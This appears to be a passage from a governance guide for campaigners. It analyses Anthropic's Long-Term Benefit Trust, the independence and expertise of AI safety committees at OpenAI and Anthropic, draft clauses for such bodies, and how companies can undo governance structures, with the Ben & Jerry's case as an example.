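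## Asking for a trust that elects the directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect most of the company's directors. The directors oversee the chief executive, who normally decides which models to release. The trustees have no general power to block a release themselves. The trust has a wider reach than OpenAI's safety committee, because directors can decide anything from the research budget to who runs the company, but it is also much slower. A campaigner who asks another company for such a trust needs to know how many directors the trustees actually control and how quickly they could use that control in a dispute.

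### The design

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it based its case on externalities, the good and bad effects of a deal on people outside it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with Anthropic over price and terms, but the public can't, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public more than almost any earlier product. It wanted some directors to answer to people who would take those effects into account.

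The trust has places for five voting trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. A Delaware trust institution serves as a sixth, administrative trustee, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the original five after a year-long search, and trustees have since chosen their own successors. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, compared this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors choose new directors.

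The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before they appoint anyone. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that they also give the board's nominating committee advance notice. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed indefinitely. The short terms make it easy to drop an inactive trustee, but a trustee who annoys three colleagues may also lose their seat within the year.

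The trust has the same legal purpose as Anthropic itself, so the trustees must see that the company responsibly balances profit, the interests of the people it affects and its mission. They have no duty to put safety first, and they may weigh profit even when deciding a safety question, where OpenAI's directors must ignore it. Campaigners who use the trust as a model should probably add OpenAI's rule.

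The trustees' power comes from the Class T stock. Under the original plan, they would use it to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried structure, and because it thought young companies work best when they have few people to satisfy.

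### How the trust has used its seats

The trustees could choose a director starting in 2023, but their first appointee, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, did not join the board until May 2024.

| Date | Seats the trust could fill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One of five | The trust appointed nobody |
| May 2024 | Rising in stages to three of five | Jay Kreps joined |
| May 2025 | Rising in stages to three of five | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joined |
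| February 2026 | Four of seven | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined |
| April 2026 | Four of seven | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined |
| May 2026 | Four of seven | Kreps resigned |
| Late October 2026 | Four of seven | His seat was still empty |

By late October, the trust's directors had therefore held a majority for only about a month, between Narasimhan's appointment and Kreps's resignation. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous training. The trust gained its right to four seats that month but did not fill them all until April.

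The empty seat matters more than it seems to. Without it, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest, as loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis of that charter, pointed out. In a dispute along those lines, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would have won. The same post urged the trust to "really get on filling that vacant seat", which was good advice. (It also had to work out by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell, because Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not mention it.)

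The trustees had one main task, and they did not finish it for five months. The delay may have innocent explanations. Few people are qualified to direct an AI company, free of conflicts and willing to take the job, and a bad appointment would do more harm than a late one.

### Who elects whom after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The listing left the trust with the power to elect four of the seven directors and changed who chooses the other three.

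Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Investors with voting preferred shares had elected a third, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Anthropic had created an investors' seat alongside the trust in 2023 to guarantee them a director of their own. Now the general shareholder vote fills all three seats, and the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can fill the seat once guaranteed to outside investors.

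The seven founders hold the Class F share through a company. A majority of them decides how to vote it, so any four of them can choose three directors. According to Lichtenberg, if no majority forms, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary Class A holders. When Anthropic filed for its listing, each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they owned about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing control.

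The share that gives the founders control disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and they may also choose to give up control ten years after the listing. The Class A holders would then elect the three directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a takeover by any new owner. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, though a large enough group of stockholders can change or end the trust.

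The biggest outside investors have almost no say in this. Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, but in non-voting Class N shares. The seven companies that bought shares privately at the listing, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, also received Class N shares. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either. However, several of Anthropic's investors also sell it chips or computing capacity, and Zinner found that their contracts set conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. There is no evidence that a supplier has used such rights to influence a safety decision.

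### The employee vote on one seat

The trust's majority has a catch. Four of seven is the smallest possible majority, and the trust does not fully control the fourth seat.

The only detailed public account of the mechanism comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, who can block it.

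Anthropic's filings support the outline of this account. Zinner found in the final prospectus that one of the trust's seats needs additional approval, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found the same in the proposed charter. Anthropic wrote on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the company's directors, and that employees' Class E shares vote "only on certain limited matters". The founders do not receive Class E shares. None of this confirms the details of the employee vote, so a lawyer drafting a similar clause should work from the charter.

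If the account is right, the trust can fill three seats without anyone else's agreement, and the founders can fill three. In a serious conflict, the employees would choose the director who breaks the deadlock.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires a company's nominating committee to be independent of management. It exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. So, because of the trust's power over the board, a founder can help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice of director. She is only one member, though, and directors chosen by the trust could outvote her if they also sit on the committee.

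There is a decent argument for asking employees. OpenAI's employees overturned the board's decision without a formal vote, by threatening to leave. A vote would give the trustees a chance to make their case before anyone resigns. Anthropic's staff also know the company's safety problems better than any outsider. But many of them own shares, and might expect a director whom the trust had picked to delay a valuable model to cost them money. Nobody knows how they would vote, but it would probably depend on whether the trustees had explained themselves, which OpenAI's directors never properly did.

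### What the trustees can do between elections

Anthropic explicitly denied the trust any authority over daily management or strategy in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In 2023 the company likewise wrote that it expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on extreme risks. Its example was making sure managers had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic dangers instead of racing to release them first.

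Some reporting has made the trust sound stronger than Anthropic's public documents do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust could block important decisions. The only direct veto over models in Anthropic's public documents covers Risk Reports that rely heavily on the danger of rival models. In every other case, the trust would have to work through its directors.

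The trustees also have several ways to learn about a decision and influence it. The company must notify them before certain major actions, and loops gave two examples from the charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of Anthropic's shares. When the company releases a model to customers, the trustees depend instead on their regular briefings and their rights to request information and an outside review.

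Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the trustees also advise the company's leadership, particularly on decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society. The trust reportedly had some influence on the limited release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. That would be a good sign, but advice works only if managers are willing to take it.

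### Is the trust a real check?

Anthropic describes the trust as strong. When it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee, Anthropic wrote that the trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". On this view, the trustees rarely need to intervene, because directors who owe them their seats will ask the right questions without prompting. The trustees can be useful without winning a public fight, as long as they choose directors like themselves and replace those who disappoint them.

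The membership of the board's safety and risk committee somewhat supports this view. In late October its members were Liddell and Narasimhan, so the trust chose both of the directors who follow model safety most closely. Anthropic (2026) also gave the trustees the closing commentary in its *Public Benefit Report*, which it plans to publish every year. If the trustees lose confidence in the company, they could easily tell the public by withholding the commentary or writing a hostile one.

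*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 online post, is the best-known sceptical case. So little was public then that it relied on a few sentences from Anthropic and its lawyers. It objected that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the company and some of its stockholders, rather than the trustees, seemed to have the power to enforce the trust.

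The second objection now looks wrong. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in October 2026, and Sharma found that it gives the voting trustees enforcement rights of their own. But a group of outside shareholders can sue only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and must keep that much until the case ends. Amazon and Google apparently cannot meet this test with their Class N shares, despite the size of those holdings. The objection about stockholders changing the trust is still serious.

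Other critics worry about the trustees themselves. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The arrangement became slightly riskier in August, when one trustee left to become an Anthropic executive.

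Some investors have the opposite complaint. Kahn reported that critics think the trust and the founders' special share together leave public shareholders little say over Anthropic's direction. The critics are right, but a trust would not be worth demanding if ordinary shareholders could easily outvote it.

The trust's record settles very little, since there is no public case of the trustees removing a director or refusing to approve a Risk Report. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of a company's commitment comes when public benefit "becomes costly". If Anthropic's trust has faced such a test, it did so in private. For now the sceptics have the stronger argument about speed, but the supporters may well be right about gradual influence, since four sympathetic directors can change a company a great deal in three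 years.

### A contested release

Suppose that on a Monday Anthropic's chief executive tells the trustees that a new model will go on sale in 14 days. Most of the trustees think the evidence of its safety is too weak. He disagrees. (The case is invented, and the times in the table are rough estimates based on how boards usually work.)

| What the trustees try | Whose agreement they need | Likely time | Would it stop the release? |
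|---|---|---|---|
| Ask him to wait | The chief executive's | A day | Only if he agrees |
| Refuse to approve the Risk Report | Nobody else's | A day | Yes, if the report relies on the danger of rival models |
| Request an outside review | The reviewers have to be available | Weeks or months | No |
| Take the dispute to the board | A majority of directors | Two days to a week | Yes, if they win the vote |
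| Fill an empty seat | Possibly the employees' | Days with a candidate ready, otherwise months | Only if the new board votes for delay |
| Replace directors who side with him | Possibly the employees' | Days with candidates ready, otherwise months | Only if the new board votes for delay |
| Sue | A court's | Weeks at the very least | Only if someone has broken the trust's terms |

The trustees would start by talking to him, and most disagreements would presumably end there. If he refuses to wait, they would next check the Risk Report's discussion of competitors. If the case for release relies heavily on the danger of other companies' models, the trustees can withhold approval. The board could then rewrite the policy after consulting them, but it would have to do so openly, during a dispute about safety.

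If the company argues instead that its own safeguards are good enough, the trustees have no veto. They can request an outside review, but that doesn't let them halt the release while the reviewers work, and two weeks is hardly enough time to hire the reviewers.

The remaining option is the board, which can overrule the chief executive and could meet by Wednesday or Thursday. If all seven seats are filled and all four of the trust's directors favor delay, the board votes 4 to 3 to delay the model. The trust's designers intended it to work this way, and the process takes less than a week.

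With one of the four seats empty, the same dispute ends in a 3-3 tie. If the listed company has kept the old rule on ties, the chief executive decides, unless the other directors can show he has a conflict of interest. The trustees could fill the seat before the meeting, but only if they already have someone in mind. If the empty seat is the designated one, the nominating committee can object and call an employee vote. Organizing a fair vote among several thousand people would take at least a week or two, and by then the model might be on sale.

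The trustees have the hardest task when the directors they elected disagree with them. This could easily happen, because directors owe their duties to the company and its purposes, so they cannot simply follow the trust's instructions, and they will have seen more of the evidence than the trustees. Suppose Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all think the model is safe. The trustees would have to remove at least some of them and install people willing to postpone a major product in their first week. The paperwork is easy, because the holder of a single share can normally vote it by signing a document. If the trustees decide by majority, as they do when choosing new trustees, three signatures would be enough. But finding replacements takes months, and the trustees needed more than five to replace one director who had resigned amicably.

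Such a purge would also alarm staff and the stock market, and it would leave the chief executive on the board, because the founders' share elects him as a director and the trust cannot remove him. A new majority could dismiss him as chief executive, but it would then face the founders, a divided workforce and suppliers with large contracts, much as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

If he says that Anthropic cannot afford to wait, the trustees should ask for figures before accepting this. Zinner found that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, or roughly $18 billion a quarter. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing, and it would still be selling its existing models during a delay. Anthropic might lose customers and its share price might fall during a three-month wait, but it would not run out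 of cash. Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch, and the trustees could ask for that calculation every year.

A late victory would still have some value, because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so a new board could withdraw a model after its release. But the board could not undo a cyberattack that someone had already carried out with the model's help.

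### What to change before copying it

The trust works quickly only if its directors already agree with the trustees and fill every seat. A company could repair much of this without giving trustees a permanent veto:

> If most of the trustees believe releasing a model would be dangerous, they may postpone the release once, for up to 45 days. The company will send them its safety assessment at least 14 days before it releases any model more capable than its existing products.

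The delay gives the trustees time to hire a reviewer, put their case to the board and, if necessary, change its members. Management will object that 45 days is a long time in AI, but the trustees can use the power only once for each model and would look foolish if the review found nothing. Anthropic already accepts that its trustees may block a release in one situation, so it is hard to argue that part-time outsiders can never be trusted with that decision.

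Empty seats need a separate clause:

> The trustees will keep a list of at least three people who have agreed to join the board at a week's notice. If one of the trust's seats has been empty for 60 days, the trustees will appoint someone from the list to serve until they find a permanent director. While any of the trust's seats is empty, a tied vote on a release blocks the release.

Trustees may dislike the deadline because it forces them to settle temporarily for a second choice. They can avoid this by looking for a successor as soon as a director considers leaving.

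A company that wants an employee vote should attach it to a seat the trust doesn't need for a majority. On a board of seven, the trust would elect five directors, and employees could settle a dispute over one of them. If the trustees lost that vote, they would still have four directors of their own choosing. Founders will resist giving up the extra seat, and campaigners who have to compromise should let them keep it and ask the company to drop the employee vote.

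## Choosing the members: safety expertise, independence and keeping the chief executive out

A committee member who hopes for a job at the company, or who can't tell a good safety test from a bad one, will seldom use the powers in these drafts to stop a release. Campaigners therefore also demand that the chief executive not be a member, that some members understand AI safety, and that all members be independent of the company. The demand for independence causes the most trouble, because people mean different things by the word.

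### Three meanings of "independent"

A member can be independent because the company doesn't employ them, because they have no financial stake in its success, or because management has no say in whether they keep their seat. A member can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, is not an OpenAI employee, but he runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models.

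Stock exchanges judge a director's independence mostly by employment and large payments. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if the company employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for anything except board service. A director who runs another firm fails if payments between the two companies exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more. For an AI developer with $20 billion in sales, 5% is $1 billion. The head of a customer that spends $900 million a year on its models could therefore pass, unless the board decided that the relationship would affect their judgement.

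OpenAI is not listed, so these rules don't bind it. It promised the attorneys general that most directors of its business, OpenAI Group, would be independent, but the agreements let that board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, has a much stricter test. It counts directors as independent only if the directorship is their only nontrivial connection to the company and its executives. Not For Private Gain took a similar approach to OpenAI in September 2026 and found that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Taylor, they were:

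- Sam Altman, who has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy
- Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer through its chatbot platform, Poe
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers

All six also sit on the nine-member board of OpenAI Group. Eight of the nine are independent if that means not being employed by OpenAI, since only Altman works there. If any commercial tie counts, only three are. OpenAI has therefore kept its promise of an independent majority only under the first definition, and it hasn't published the definition it uses.

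The strict test probably excludes some people it shouldn't. BNY is a very large bank, and Vince has little personal reason to care whether OpenAI's next model comes out in March or May. Taylor's tie looks more serious because his company builds its product with OpenAI's models. But a drafter can't assess each director's motives in advance, and a safety committee loses very little by excluding a few bankers whose ties are harmless.

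Management's influence over reappointment is harder to test for. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board's nominating committee, which the company's exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules allows. The trustees are better protected. According to Anthropic, they hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. A trustee might well want to keep that pay, but the other trustees decide on reappointment, and management only has a right to be consulted about new trustees.

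### Keeping the chief executive out

OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of May 2024 consisted of Altman, three other directors (Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and five employees who ultimately reported to him. That summer five US senators wrote to Altman with questions about OpenAI's safety practices and treatment of whistleblowers. In September Altman, Taylor and all the employees left the committee. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone joined them.

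The case for excluding the chief executive from the committee is strong. At OpenAI he normally decides whether to release a model, so as a member he would be reviewing his own decisions. Employees would also have to criticize his plans in front of him. The main argument for including him is that he knows more about the company than anyone else, but the committee can invite him to answer questions and ask him to leave before it discusses the answers. The independent directors of listed companies already have to meet regularly without management.

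Altman left the committee but still sits on the Foundation's board, and a board ordinarily chooses the members of its own committees. Unless OpenAI has an unpublished rule against it, he can vote on who reviews his decisions. A demand should therefore bar the chief executive from helping to choose the committee's members as well as from attending its meetings.

### Who understands AI safety

The table lists everyone OpenAI has named to the SSC since it became independent, and Anthropic's trustees and safety committee members as of late October 2026.

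| Body | Member | Main experience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Zico Kolter (chair) | Machine learning professor |
| | Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher |
| | Paul Nakasone | Retired general; led the National Security Agency |
| | Adam D'Angelo | Software executive |
| | Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former Sony executive |
| Anthropic's trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Runs a global health charity |
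| | Richard Fontaine | Runs a national-security think tank |
| | Ben Bernanke | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| | Chris Stubbs | Astrophysicist |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan | Physician; runs the drug company Novartis |
| | Chris Liddell | Former Microsoft and General Motors executive and White House official |

OpenAI's committee is stronger on AI. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a research center on the subject and later tested advanced models for the US government. He and Kolter can read a technical safety report and notice what is missing. Nakasone knows a lot about hacking, which has been OpenAI's most pressing danger this year.

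Anthropic's trust started out with more of this expertise. Christiano was one of its five original trustees in 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The others were Shah, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* recorded that Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and that Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. Fontaine joined in 2025. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar arrived. Bernanke joined in July, Cuéllar left in August and Stubbs joined in October, leaving one seat empty. Going by these announcements, the trust had not had five trustees at once since December 2023.

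Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise in its prospectus, but none of the current trustees has made a career in it. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This seems right, but it is only partly a criticism, because the trustees mainly choose directors and judge whether to believe management, and Bernanke has more experience than most AI researchers of weighing confident experts' advice in a crisis. Kahn quoted Daniela Amodei praising Stubbs for following the evidence even against the prevailing wisdom of his field, which is a useful habit in a trustee.

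The gap matters more because the two directors who follow safety for Anthropic's board share it. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic, so he knows what it is like to need permission to sell a product. Liddell knows large companies and government. But neither they nor the trustees have a background in testing AI models for danger. When Anthropic's staff tell them a test is adequate, they have to trust the staff or find an outside expert.

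### One board or two

Overlapping boards weaken independence at OpenAI even where directors have no commercial ties. A director of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group who votes for a new product on one board will find it awkward to object to it on the other. The two roles also carry different duties, because the Group's directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests on matters other than safety and security.

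The attorneys general dealt with a small part of this problem by requiring a second director, besides the SSC's chair, who sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano took that seat in September 2026. He and Kolter have two of the Foundation's eleven votes, so the nine directors who serve on both boards can outvote them. The two have more influence on the SSC, where they would hold two of five seats if its other members haven't changed. A better rule would have required a majority of the committee to be directors with no seat on the business's board.

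The agreements require annual training for the other nine on their duties to each board. The business's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver it. A lawyer who worked only for the nonprofit would be a better teacher, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the nonprofit's board has one.

Christiano's appointment also limits his work for the government. He is still a senior technical adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. So few people have his experience that a company's safety committee and the government have to compete for them.

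### From trustee to executive

In August 2026 Cuéllar, who had been a trustee overseeing Anthropic since January, left that role to work for the company. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported that he would be its first chief global affairs officer and would answer to Daniela Amodei. He had taken over a research center at Stanford only the month before, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026).

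There is no evidence that he went easy on Anthropic in the hope of a job. He was very well qualified for the job, having been a California Supreme Court justice and worked in the Obama White House. But a trustee who is discussing a job with management is no longer independent of it. Outsiders don't know when those talks began, so they may have overlapped with decisions he made as a trustee. The effect on the remaining trustees may be worse, because they now know that Anthropic gives senior jobs to people who have overseen it. Neither Anthropic nor the trust has announced a cooling-off period, a fixed time during which a former overseer can't work for the company.

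Stubbs's appointment raises a milder version of the same concern. He helped Harvard's largest faculty get access to AI models, including Claude, and stepped down as its AI adviser less than three weeks before he joined the trust, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Cuéllar, now an Anthropic executive, sits on Harvard's highest governing body. These links are too remote to disqualify Stubbs, but the trust should have disclosed them instead of leaving student journalists to connect them.

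### What other industries have learned

Research on ordinary companies gives little reason to think that independence works by itself. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black compared more than 900 large US companies in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002). They found that unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but found no evidence that these companies' results improved afterwards.

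Companies choose their own directors, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas avoided this problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010) by studying companies that new US rules had forced to add outsiders. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business, for example because many stock analysts followed it and made similar forecasts. It got worse where information was hard to get. An AI developer with secret models and fast-changing technology surely belongs in the second group.

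The definition of independence matters too. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim examined social ties between directors and chief executives, such as having served in the military or gone to university together. Of the boards they studied, 87% were independent by the usual standard, but only 62% were when social ties were also counted. The boards that passed both tests paid chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

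Banks are a closer comparison, because their failures also hurt people who own no shares. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored about 70 large US bank groups on the standing of their chief risk officer and the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it, though cautious banks may have been more likely to set up strong risk committees in the first place. But in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. These directors understood the risks and apparently thought them worth taking.

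Boeing added a safety committee to its board after a disaster, but this did not prevent further safety failures. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In August 2019 Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee, chaired by a retired admiral who had been on the board for a decade, and a new internal safety department reported to it. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, and a Delaware court let their lawsuit proceed in 2021. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The next month, experts convened by the US aviation regulator reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety culture.

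One company's experience is weak evidence, and the committee may have prevented accidents that nobody will ever hear about. But its failure resembles OpenAI's in July, when employees far below the SSC saw the warning signs and no one is known to have told the SSC.

Most of this research applies only loosely to AI safety bodies. The studies of ordinary companies measure what is good for shareholders, whereas a safety body will sometimes have to make decisions that cost them money. Far too few AI companies have such bodies for anyone to run a similar study. The lesson about information is the most likely to apply, because it doesn't depend on what the directors are trying to achieve.

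### Knowledge or distance

Campaigners would like every member to be an expert with no ties to the industry, but such people are rare. Most people who understand advanced models well have worked for a developer, own shares in one or might want a job at one. People without such ties often need months to learn what questions to ask.

Kinds of knowledge other than AI expertise also matter. Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that OpenAI's directors damaged the mission they were protecting when they dismissed Altman in 2023, because the safety-minded directors and many safety researchers later left. Those directors cared about safety, and one of them was among the world's leading AI researchers, but they lacked experience of managing a contested decision in a large company, which Bernanke and Liddell have.

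If campaigners have to choose, they should be strict about independence and more flexible about expertise, because a committee can make up for a lack of expertise by hiring staff, but not for a lack of independence. But members who know nothing about AI can't tell whether their staff are any good, and managers can easily overwhelm them with detail. Two technical members out of five should be enough to prevent that. The banks' experience suggests choosing people who have previously told a developer something it didn't want to hear, since expertise alone doesn't make anyone cautious.

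### A composition clause

This draft is for a safety committee of five:

> No member may work for the company, sit on its board, own its shares or run a firm that does more than $[1 million] of business with it a year. The same applies to anyone who has done so in the past three years, except that former shareholders may join once they have sold their shares. At least two members must have done technical work on AI safety. The chief executive takes no part in choosing members.

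Only two of the five SSC members in the table, Kolter and Christiano, could apparently serve under this clause, since the other three also sit on the business's board. The clause makes an exception for former shareholders because many experts were once paid in shares.

> Each member serves one six-year term, and no two terms end in the same year. The other members fill an empty seat within 90 days. They may remove a colleague only for misconduct, incapacity or repeated absence, by unanimous vote and with published reasons.

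Members who serve a single long term can't be reappointed, so they don't have to please anyone to keep their seats. The drawback is that the committee has to keep a member who attends every meeting but does little work. Members who choose their own successors may also pick people who think like them, so campaigners could ask for an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, to fill one of the seats.

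> A member who discusses a job with the company must tell the other members the same day and leave the committee if the talks continue. The company will not employ or pay a member for two years after they leave the committee.

Under this clause, Anthropic could not have hired Cuéllar until August 2028. Some good candidates will refuse to serve on these terms, but a generous fixed fee would persuade some of them. The clause needs legal review in California, which restricts agreements that stop people from taking jobs.

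> The committee hires and dismisses its own staff, including at least [three] people who can test models themselves. The company pays for them and gives them the same access to models and safety data as its own testers.

These employees make the committee less dependent on what managers choose to report. Their contracts should include the same two-year ban on joining the company, or the best of them may come to see the committee as a route to a job there.

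## Protecting a body from the people who can change it

Whoever can amend the document that contains rules like these can delete them. That is usually the company, because people who create a governance body tend to keep the power to change or abolish it. The remedy is entrenchment, which means requiring more than an ordinary decision to change a rule, such as a very large majority. A drafter has to entrench more than the sentence that creates the body, because a company can get rid of a troublesome committee or trust without formally abolishing it.

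### Ways to undo a body

The most direct way to change a governance body is to amend the company's charter. In Delaware this takes a board resolution and, by default, the votes of a majority of the shares. The same majority is enough for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC), because the state dropped a two-thirds requirement in 2020. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, that state's version of a PBC. The public learned of a change in August 2025, when CNBC reported that xAI had given up the status by May 2024, around the time Musk was first suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

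A body that holds its own class of shares is safer. Delaware law gives a class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, so a trust that holds the whole class can block the amendment. But this right doesn't automatically cover mergers. A company could merge with its own subsidiary and adopt a new charter without those rights, unless the old charter protects the class against changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", a phrase that is easy to leave out.

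A trust also has a trust agreement, with its own rules on who can amend it. Morley and colleagues listed three ways to amend the agreement for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), none of which appear in the charter. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change alone.

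A company can weaken the body's control without taking away its shares, by converting them into ordinary stock, issuing new voting shares or adding seats to the board. Fried and Reiter (2026) found in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that Anthropic's charter, as of early 2026, barred the company from changing the number of directors without the trust's consent unless the trust filled at least half of any new seats. This preserves the trust's majority however large the board becomes.

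The same charter also had a provision that worked against the trust. Certain decisions, listed in a private agreement with investors, could require the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' own director. The trust's seats would have fallen just short of 61% on either the seven-member board, where it has four seats (57%), or the five-member board originally planned, where it would have had three (60%). This looks deliberate. By September 2026 Anthropic had removed the rule from the charter, according to loops, though investors may have kept similar rights in the private agreement.

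The last two methods need no amendment. A company can move its models, computers or staff to another entity that the body doesn't control, as would have happened if OpenAI's employees had moved to Microsoft, which was preparing to take them in 2023. It can also leave the body's seats empty, or make it hard for anyone to fill them.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

The owners of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, used several of these methods against a board that looked well protected. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000, it agreed to an independent board of eleven. Unilever appointed two members, and the other nine chose their own successors. Nobody could remove one of the nine unless a majority of them asked. The board looked after the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed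 the chief executive.

This worked for two decades without a public fight. In 2008, by the board's account, its objections persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open. Then, in July 2021, at the board's insistence and over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their pension funds' Unilever investments in response. Unilever's share price also fell sharply, but the company published disappointing results at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall the board caused.

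In June 2022 Unilever transferred to the licensee the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked. The board kept all its powers, but they no longer applied to the business in dispute. The board sued, settled, and sued again in 2024. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said it did so because the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit.

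Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. Their protection against removal did not help them because Magnum had technically not removed them. The remaining independent directors then resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which the new bylaws also required. By late January 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left on the board. Magnum reportedly planned to choose a new independent chair, who would choose the other independent directors.

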